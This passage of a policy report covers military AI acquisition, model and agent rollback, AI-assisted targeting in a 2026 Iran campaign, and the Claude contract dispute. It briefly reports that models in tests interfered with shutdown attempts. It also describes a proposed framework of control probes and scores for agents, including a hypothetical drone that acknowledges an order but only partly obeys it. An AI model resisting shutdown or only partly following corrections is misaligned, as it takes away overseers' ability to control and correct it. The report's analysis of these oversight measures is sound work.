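The standard clauses may not apply to a prototype. The Army bought NGC2's prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which GAO notes are outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts. The Army's power to pause or end the work therefore depends on the terms of each agreement. The September 2026 instruction makes such agreements one of the default ways to buy through the software pathway.

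That instruction also says contracts for online software "should" provide help with leaving the service and let the government export its data in formats that do not belong to the supplier. "Must" would have been better, because a force that can't recover its data will find it very hard to leave.

General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, said in July 2026 that the Army would abandon parts of NGC2 that did not perform as advertised. That is realistic for one of the 40 applications, but less so for the data layer, because they all depend on it. In October the Army awarded Anduril up to $1.8 billion to continue developing it, according to *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026).

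### Thirty days to field a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote the strategy's judgement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In July, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll made a similar argument for NGC2, saying the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough" (US Army, *Army leaders*, 2026).

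There are good reasons to hurry, since a new model may correct faults in the old one and an enemy may be improving its own systems. But 30 days leaves little time for field tests. If a model had to be as reliable as a flight termination system, it would need to complete about 3,000 trials without a dangerous error. At 100 trials a day, that would take the whole month, and a single dangerous error would mean more trials.

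The strategy also pushes officials to share data more freely. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, anyone who refuses data to a cleared user with a valid purpose must justify the refusal within seven days. This rule is compatible with good security, but it makes the controls missing from the 2025 prototype more important. Without them, an official cannot limit access by role or see what users do, and so cannot tell whether a user's purpose is valid.

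The September 2026 instruction restores some caution. A person must review and approve AI-written changes to functions critical to safety or security, and developers remain accountable for the code. Software must have ways to roll back or recover. For AI systems, officials must set performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them in use. The instruction does not specify what happens when a system falls below its benchmark, so officials could watch performance decline without having to suspend the system. It also exempts software developed with certain research and prototype funds until the software enters acquisition or operational use. A prototype that soldiers use for a year in what is described as testing could therefore be exempt.

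Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as insider threats and poisoned training data. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to AI contractors, but it must also weigh the security benefits against slower development. An update to Congress was due on 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article published after that date, argues that the content of the framework matters more than the update.

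One of the schemes the framework is supposed to build on, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, has since become weaker. Its Phase 2 was going to require outside assessors to check many defence contractors. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the Pentagon paused that phase in July but kept self-assessments. MeriTalk reports that a memo of 3 September then required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts.

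The Pentagon cited an estimate that an outside assessment would cost each small business that needed one $593,800, which could keep useful suppliers away. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance shows a company's condition only at one point in time. Both objections are reasonable, but self-assessment also covers only one point in time, and it lets suppliers judge their own work. Section 1513 could still lead to useful contract terms, but it does not name anyone who must suspend an AI system after an attack.

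### Does fast release make repair faster?

Supporters of fast release argue that the process that delivers new features every week can deliver repairs just as quickly. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told reporters that taking the finished system apart for security scans "would take forever". A speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing complained that developers can produce software in minutes, hours or days, but certifying and fielding it takes much longer.

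The repairs of September 2025 support this argument, since the suppliers fixed many serious faults within weeks. But they were working on a prototype during peacetime. Fast release can also introduce more faults, and nobody repairs a fault before finding it. The average number of serious faults in a system at any time is roughly

faults introduced per year × (days to find each + days to fix each) ÷ 365

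The table compares four ways of running the same system, using invented numbers.

| Release schedule | Faults a year | Days to find | Days to fix | Average number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large releases a year | 20 | 60 | 120 | 9.9 |
| Weekly releases, equally careful testing | 20 | 60 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Weekly releases, less testing | 50 | 60 | 7 | 9.2 |
| Weekly releases, less testing and poor monitoring | 50 | 120 | 7 | 17.4 |

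Fast release is a clear improvement if the testing stays as good. If the testing gets worse, most of the benefit disappears, and poor monitoring can leave the system less safe than it was with two releases a year. Once repairs take only a week, making them faster helps little. In the second row, cutting the repair time to one day would reduce the average from 3.7 faults to 3.3, while halving the time to find faults would reduce it to 2.0. The Pentagon would therefore probably gain more from better logs and more testers than from faster releases.

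Repairing an AI model can take longer than correcting a faulty permission in a few lines of code, because engineers also have to check for new errors, as with the retrained munition and the buses. A fast release system can also deliver a badly retrained model quickly.

A finished repair also has to reach the soldiers. The connection failures in the Mojave would have delayed updates as well as messages, and an enemy would try to cause more such failures. If a patch is ready in one day but a platoon is disconnected for three, its soldiers may keep using the faulty version for two days after the patch is ready. They need to hear about the fault by voice radio and have a paper map or another fallback until the patch arrives.

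## Returning a model or an agent to an earlier version

When an update introduces a fault, a rollback is usually quicker than a patch, because engineers have already written and tested the older version and officials have approved it. A rollback does not help if the older version has the same fault, and it may bring back problems that the update fixed.

Rollback is much less effective for AI agents, programs that act through other software, such as by sending messages or changing files. Engineers can restore an agent's earlier version in minutes, but this does not undo the actions the agent has already taken.

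### The steps of a rollback

If an army updates the vehicle-recognition model on its drones from version 5 to version 6, and crews then report that it marks tractors as armoured vehicles, someone has to establish whether the update is to blame. Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a Pentagon checklist, tells teams to monitor for gradual drift, poor data and changes in how and where a system operates. For example, if the harvest has just begun, version 5 might make the same mistake. The quickest check is to run both versions on the same recent images.

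The programme office then freezes all other changes and saves the logs and a copy of the faulty version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, recommends that engineers do this before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If version 6 is dangerous in the meantime, a commander must also suspend the function.

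The fault may be older than the first complaint, so restoring the previous version, version 5, may not remove it. If engineers added mislabelled pictures of tractors when they trained version 4, and nobody flew over farmland until summer, the office has to go back to version 3.

The rest of the system may have changed since the earlier version was in use. The cameras may send images in a new format, or staff may have rewritten their prompts (the instructions they give a language model) to suit the newer version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure that covers settings, stored memory and the versions of connected tools, as well as the model.

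*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American and allied agencies, advises organisations to prepare for a quick return to the "last known good state". It also advises fully evaluating a different version of a model before deploying it, which can slow that return. An office can do both by testing the old version in advance, rerunning the evaluation on version 5 whenever it changes the cameras or other equipment.

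A few units should receive the old version before the rest. Suppose the old version crashes on average once every 100 flying hours when run with the new camera software. With ten drones flying ten hours each, the chance of seeing at least one crash is 63%. With thirty drones, it is 95%.

To confirm the rollback, each drone should report a hash of the model it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A log of sent updates is weaker evidence, because a drone may receive the file but fail to install it. The office then records who ordered the rollback, why, and which units have completed it.

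The *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* from the Pentagon's Tradewind AI asks each programme who decides on a rollback and who decides to deactivate the system, but leaves the answers to the programme. The official who granted the authorisation to operate may also have a say. Under the DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorisation, but that official makes the final decision. The programme office should establish the official's role in a rollback before an emergency.

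### What to keep, and what an old version brings back

To restore an earlier version, engineers need the old model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings, the code around it, and the test sets that show whether it works. The NSA recommends keeping all of these under version control and storing an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof place, with the keys kept elsewhere. A digital signature on each release lets a drone check that the file came from the programme office. Without one, an enemy could supply a doctored "old version" during a rollback.

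The Pentagon guide suggests storing models in a catalogue and packaging them in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs to run. But to protect secrets, its rules for decommissioning a system call for the secure disposal of weights, test results and containers. An office that applied these rules to every superseded version would destroy the one it might soon need again. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the office may never have held a copy, so the contract has to specify how long the supplier will keep old versions available.

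Returning to an old version also brings back its security holes. If version 6 fixed a flaw that let an enemy hide vehicles under a printed pattern, returning to version 5 restores the flaw, and the enemy may know about it by now. An enemy could also provoke a rollback by making the new version look faulty. Because of these risks, many devices refuse to install anything older than their current version unless engineers supply a specially signed release. The best solution is often to put version 5's model inside version 6's patched software and issue the combination as version 7. This keeps the security fixes in the surrounding code, but any weakness in the old model itself, such as failing to detect vehicles under the printed pattern, would still return.

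The right choice can therefore differ by place. A unit in farmland may be safer with version 5, while one facing an enemy that uses the printed pattern may be safer with version 6. But running both versions makes it harder to know which drone has which fault.

### Units that are hard to reach

Software changes can take a long time to reach the front, as the US Army found in 1991. On 11 February, the office responsible for Patriot learned from Israeli data that the radar tracked Scud missiles less accurately the longer a battery ran. The cause was a small error in how its computer handled time. After eight hours, the radar's search area had shifted by 20%, and after about 20 hours the radar would miss the missile entirely.

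The Army's Patriot Project Office released corrected software on 16 February 1991. It reached Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, on 26 February, a day after a Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that the Patriot battery protecting the area had been running for more than 100 hours. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

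A rollback probably would not have helped, because the error came from the limits of a computer designed in the 1970s, and earlier software most likely had the same error. But restarting a battery reset its clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds. On 21 February the office warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. A message telling them to restart every eight hours might have saved the soldiers in Dhahran, and the office could have sent it by radio.

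Radio links make distribution faster today, but many units still spend days out of contact. Suppose the army releases the old model to 200 drones to replace a faulty version. Each drone has a 60% chance of connecting on any given day and switches as soon as it connects. After three days, about 13 drones (200 × 0.4³) still run the faulty version.

That figure assumes that every drone has the same chance of connecting each day. In practice, a drone that was offline yesterday is likely to be offline today, because it is still in the same jammed valley. The last column of the table keeps the average at 60% but divides the fleet into 120 drones that connect easily (a 90% chance each day) and 80 that rarely do (15%).

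| Days since release | Still faulty if all drones connect equally often | Still faulty if 80 drones rarely connect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 59 |
| 3 | 13 | 49 |
| 5 | 2 | 35 |
| 7 | Fewer than 1 | 26 |

Both fleets look the same after the first day, so an early progress report would not reveal the problem. The drones that remain faulty are also probably the ones closest to the enemy, where a mistake is most dangerous. Testing the old version on a few drones first adds to the delay. If ten drones test it for a day before the other 190 can receive it, about 30 drones are still faulty on day three instead of 13, even in the equal fleet.

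A disconnected device normally keeps using the last approved model it received, as the founder of Scaleout, a supplier of battlefield AI, explains in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity*. This default is sensible unless that model is faulty. Until the device reconnects, commanders can warn the crews by voice radio, as they can when a patch is late.

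A drone's hardware also affects whether and how quickly it can return to an earlier model. A drone with room for two models can keep the old one in reserve and switch back to it when it receives a command of a few bytes. If it has room for only one, it has to download the old model again. A two-gigabyte file would take almost four and a half hours over a link that carries one megabit a second, and a drone that loses power halfway through may have no working model. Some equipment can run only the version built for its chip, so if that version is faulty, the only alternative is to run no model.

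Classified networks are separate by design, so each has its own copy of a model, and somebody may have to carry the old version across on a disk. The Pentagon guide requires every system that hosts a model to have security evidence about it in its authorisation file, and requires a scan whenever someone adds a model. Swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer.

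Allies have their own approval procedures and may keep using version 6 after the Americans have dropped it. If the two versions label vehicles differently, one army's software could misread the other's reports. Allies can also find faults that the supplier's forces miss. In 1991 the Israelis had data on the Patriot error because they had attached recorders to their batteries, while American commanders had left theirs off, fearing the recorders would cause a shutdown.

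### What a rollback cannot undo

An agent has a memory of its task as well as a model. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this memory, which engineers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the outside world, which they can reverse only in part.

Suppose engineers save a copy of a supply agent's memory at 9.00. At 9.10 the agent orders fuel to the wrong depot, edits the brigade's shared plan and tells a second agent to reroute a convoy. Staff notice at 10.00 and restore the 9.00 copy. The fuel lorries are still on the road, the plan is still wrong, and the second agent still has the instruction to reroute the convoy. The restored agent has no memory of ordering the fuel, so it may order it again.

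*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that restoring a saved copy can repeat outside actions unless the system has recorded which ones it already released. The agent may also word its second request slightly differently, so the receiving computer treats it as new. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can exploit a rollback to replay actions or reuse authority that the agent has already exhausted.

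*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. The supply agent's edit to the plan might meet all three if nobody outside the brigade had used it. The fuel order fails the third condition as soon as a driver sets off.

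Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files or sending messages. They put 333 in the most easily reversed class, which includes tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These are draft ratings of mostly civilian tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones. Most of the other 73 tools were moved to a less reversible class, so the draft may understate how hard it is to undo what agents do with these tools.

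The experiments also show that a careless undo can itself do damage. When somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the two sets of changes preserved the later work if it was in a different paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to settle. In the brigade's plan, simply restoring the saved copy at 10.00 could delete a new minefield that an engineer had marked at 9.30.

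The effects of a faulty version also spread through other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* considers a rollback partial until the agents and stored data that depended on that version have also passed tests. The supply staff would therefore have to trace the convoy instruction, cancel it, and check whether the second agent had passed it on.

Few systems support this kind of tracing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability". In the vast majority of the systems it covers, an agent that had acted on bad information would have no list of decisions to repair and no way to return to a state known to be good.

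Stopping the agent early limits the damage, but even that can be difficult. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In another case, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

Designers can instead delay actions that are hard to reverse. *Cordon* (2026) proposes software that holds back an agent's outside effects until the software has checked the whole task. The fuel order, the edit and the convoy instruction would all wait, and the check might catch the wrong depot before any of them took effect. This suits planning that takes hours much better than warnings of incoming fire, which may be useless if delayed.

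Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States are more cautious in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers defence as well as civilian users. They recommend rollback mechanisms, gradual increases in an agent's freedom, and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. They say people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until methods mature, they would put reversibility ahead of efficiency and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would exclude most of what an army might want from an agent in a command network, even though one of the six agencies, the NSA, is part of the Pentagon.

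### A proposed framework for military agents

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep controls separate from the AI software. This separation is one of the principles behind the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, which Sahoo (2026) proposed in March in *The Controllability Trap*. Its main idea is to measure how much control people have over an agent during a mission, and to restrict the agent as that control weakens.

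The framework covers six ways of losing control. Each has a preventive measure and a metric.

| Failure | Preventive measure | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an order | Test its interpretations before deployment, including with planted false information | How closely its interpretations match what operators meant |
| It accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | Certify that corrections work | Actual change divided by intended change |
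| It trusts its own evidence over the operator's | Make it report its confidence and sources, and defer to explicit overrides | Largest gap between its confidence and the operator's on any key question |
| Many small actions add up to something irreversible | Give it a budget for irreversible actions | Share of the budget left |
| The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Schedule regular check-ins | Time since the last one |
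| One compromised agent makes the others defensive and harder to correct | Have agents report odd behaviour to an operator instead of reacting to it | Share of the group that responds and follows orders |

To detect failures, software converts each metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest value as the overall "Control Quality Score", because an average would let five good results hide one bad one. Operators also send "control probes", small harmless corrections that the agent cannot tell apart from real orders, to check whether it still obeys.

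The corrective measures depend on the score. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 operators check more often. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 it needs approval for each action, and below 0.2 it goes into a preset safe state. Commanders can also cut a compromised agent off from its group or order a "belief reset", which returns some or all of the agent's picture of the world to a neutral or verified starting point. A belief reset rolls back the agent's memory but doesn't change the model's weights.

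Sahoo divides the work among five groups. Developers build the controls, and procurement agencies test them before buying. Commanders set the budgets and respond to the score. National regulators set standards and audit compliance, and international bodies develop shared norms. Any fall in the score below 0.6 leads to a review of what happened and who was responsible.

In Sahoo's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false signs of a valuable target. Three drones treat the signs as real, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders all the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score drops to 0.58, which limits the whole group to reversible actions. A partial belief reset raises the score to 0.71. Twenty-two minutes after the false data arrived,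 the score is 0.86 and the mission is back to normal.

The scenario is an illustration, and Sahoo reports no experiment with real agents or crews. Some of its numbers are inconsistent. The score is the lowest of six metrics, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget left. The drones had 71% of that budget left when the score was 0.71, so the score could reach 0.86 only if somebody topped up the budget, and Sahoo does not mention this in the scenario. Using the budget lowers the score even when the agent is behaving perfectly. Once an agent has used more than 40% of it, the score falls below 0.6 and the agent may take only reversible actions, so it can never use the rest without a top-up.

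It is also unclear what enforces the limit at 0.58. Sahoo wants restrictions to operate outside the agent, but describes an external block on its tools only below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit may depend on the drone cooperating, when it has just partly ignored an order. The belief reset corrects what the drone believes about the river, but the scenario has no step for recalling reports the drone has already sent.

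Sahoo acknowledges that researchers still have to calibrate the metrics and find out whether commanders can handle the extra work. The budget also requires a reliable score for how irreversible each action is, and the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's ratings suggest that such a score will be hard to produce. An enemy could exploit the framework by feeding agents odd data until their score falls and they stop being useful. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them slightly, but a commander who does not know exactly when the drones will stop acting may find it harder to plan around them.

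## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which finds and ranks possible targets. People still order the attacks. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 165 people, many of them children. The evidence so far suggests that outdated intelligence is a more likely cause than the software. Switching Maven off would probably not have prevented the strike, but holding back targets with old records until they were rechecked might have.

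### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven came out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and its main supplier is Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the program works. It first collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything in the video that might be a target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user then selects a target, and the program lists the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

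Maven also includes a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war. Users can question such a model in ordinary English, give it documents, or ask it to find patterns in thousands of detections. According to The Decoder, a news site citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past results, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

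Military and company officials insist that people stayed in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, denied that AI was picking the targets. Both statements are compatible with the newspapers' accounts, because a program that ranks hundreds of targets influences which ones a busy officer looks at first but does not make the final choice.

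CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The time people spent on each target is harder to establish. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds a strike. Sankar's company sells the software, and "planning" may leave out earlier work to establish what each target was, so the figure doesn't show that anyone approved a strike in 14 seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war.

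### The strike on the school

In March, officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the missile strike on the school. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The school's building had once been part of a military complex. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly describes a probable intelligence error on the target list. WRTV's headline puts the number of dead at 165, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175.

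Someone could have found the error before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school at the site and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old data would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

Later reports suggest that the military had better information than that. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said that this had directly contributed to the strike. The Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts about the need to re-verify, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence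 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

These accounts are consistent if different people saw different things. For example, a senior officer might have waived the re-check for a whole batch of targets, and a reviewer would then have seen one target that looked routine. This is a guess, and nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous sources. The formal investigation was to include everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Members of Congress demanded its findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon does not seem to have released them since.

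AI's role is the least settled point. Semafor's sources blame people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten misidentified civilians in 2021. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it can amplify existing failures. This is plausible because an outdated record does more harm when a force can act on a thousand records in a day.

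It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it, or only displayed a target that planners had already listed. If the program ranked the school highly, engineers should change how it treats old records, but changing the AI would achieve little if it only displayed the target. Investigators may not be able to establish which it did. Tech Policy Press reported that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

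If CNN's sources are right, the software issued a correct warning and people overrode it. Under the timing condition, the problem was detected before the strike, and the failure was in the decision. Switching the platform off that morning would have removed the warning too and left the old coordinates on the list.

### What changed afterwards

No public evidence shows that anyone suspended Maven, a data source or a targeting procedure because of the strike. On 9 March, nine days later, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg instead ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately budgeted programme. CSIS adds that the Pentagon's next budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. (The Pentagon did remove Claude, but over a contract dispute that had nothing to do with Minab.)

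The intelligence databases have long had problems. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been late in replacing an old database, MIDB, with a new one, MARS. When asked about the databases' flaws and the delay, a spokesperson spoke only of the analysts' thorough work, The Decoder reports. In July, CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

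Commanders may have made corrections without announcing them. They could have rechecked the remaining targets that had old records in March, and wartime secrecy would be a fair reason not to say so. But other commands and allies that use the same data need to know about such a fault, and the public cannot judge whether they know.

### Ways to stop advice

A halt to advisory software also has to cover the targets already on the list. The table compares four options.

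| Option | Would it have protected the school? | Cost in tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the program's recommendations | Probably not, because planners would still have had the old record | Very high; on CSIS's figure, about 100 targets on the first day instead of 1,000 |
| Remove a data source | Yes, if planners also dropped the targets that relied on it | High for a whole database, lower for old records only |
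| Lower the permitted rate | Only if staff used the time to look at new evidence | In proportion; half the rate means half the strikes |
| Require a second check against recent evidence | Probably, because the new walls and entrance were visible | Mostly extra staff; some delay if they are short |

Central Command could order any of these for its own operations. The Defense Intelligence Agency could withdraw its own records for all users, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which Feinberg's memo put in charge of Maven, could presumably turn off a function across the department.

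A commander could pause part of Maven. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. If that is right, turning off the language model alone would cut targeting speed by four-fifths. Turning it off would make sense if the model had invented a fact about a target, but would not correct a wrong database entry.

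Removing the database would block the wrong entry, but also thousands of correct ones. Withholding only the records that nobody has checked since a certain date would be better. Planners can do most of this before a war begins, without slowing operations. The first day's list probably contained many fixed sites that the military had known about for years.

A lower strike rate is the easiest restriction to order, but its benefit is also the easiest to overrate. If one target in 1,000 is wrong (an invented figure), a force that strikes 13,000 targets will hit about 13 wrong ones, whether it takes 38 days or 76. Slowing down prevents mistakes only if somebody finds them in the extra time. An officer who looks at an outdated photograph of a military base for ten minutes instead of one will still not see that the site has changed.

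A second check has the same weakness if both reviewers use the same evidence. If each independently misses one wrong target in ten, together they miss one in 100. But if both rely on the same outdated file, the second reviewer will miss nearly everything the first missed. So the second check has to use new evidence, such as a satellite image from the past month.

Suppose that checking a target takes an analyst half an hour, and that analysts work ten hours a day. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 50 analysts one day. A team of 20 would need two and a half days, but could keep up with the later pace of 400 a day. If only one record in five is old enough to need checking, ten analysts could finish the first day's checks in a day. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.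 On these invented numbers, the Pentagon would find it hard to reply that checking was not feasible.

Software could do the first check of a target list. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would take seconds. An enemy could exploit the check by labelling a missile depot as a school on a public map, so a mismatch should lead to a review rather than automatic removal from the list.

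None of this works if officers can dismiss the warning, as CNN's sources say they did. The program could instead block a target with an old record until a named officer has confirmed it against recent evidence. A day's delay usually matters little for a building that has stood in the same place for a decade. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive off within minutes, so commanders would need an exception for fleeting targets. The exception should not extend to buildings just because the force is in a hurry.

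### Can people verify targets at this speed?

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI and human rights. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon. Oliverio reports a warning from the hearing that human approval may not be enough, which challenges Cooper's assurance about final decisions.

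The warning has good grounds. Just Security describes "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, and cites reports that Israeli operators often treated the output of a targeting system called Lavender as if it were a human decision. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003. Maven's image recognition was also only about 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. The software has probably improved a good deal since then, and image recognition does not seem to have caused the error at Minab.

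Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called in June for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states agree on rules. A moratorium goes much further than any of the four options above. It would prevent errors that begin in the software, but also remove tools that could find old records or compare new images with old ones.

The military argues that faster analysis leaves more time for judgement. Cooper said that AI sifts data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In an interview that CSIS quotes, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it.

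Cukor's rough figure of 3% comes to 18 minutes in a ten-hour day. Suppose an analyst used to handle one target a day and software now does all the collecting. With ten targets a day, the analyst has an hour for each, more than three times as long as before. Above about 33 targets a day, each gets less thought than it did under the old system, so the military's reply can be right at ten times the old speed but not at 100 times.

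Commanders may not spend the time that AI saves on judgement. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The Army used that gain to do the same work with fewer people. In Iran, at least part of the gain went into striking more targets.

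Evidence from earlier campaigns is limited. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which may explain the rise.

The Pentagon could provide better evidence by publishing how long officers spend on each target and how many they reject, but a low rejection rate could mean either good proposals or careless approval. To help tell these apart, testers could run an exercise in which they plant false targets among the real ones, such as a school that old records list as a military site, and count how many the officers catch when they review 100, 400 and 1,000 targets a day.

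## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

On 27 February 2026, the day before the first strikes of the campaign against Iran, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He gave the Pentagon six months to replace them, including Claude, the language model inside Maven. Removing Claude took just over seven months. Officials argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off, or change its behaviour, in the middle of an operation. The evidence in court was that it could do neither, and the government later stopped pressing the point.

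### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, which staff used through contractors' platforms. The military's terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after both sides had submitted their evidence, is the fullest public account.

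In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

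Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk". Allyn (2026), in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, describes this label as typically applying to contractors from hostile countries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
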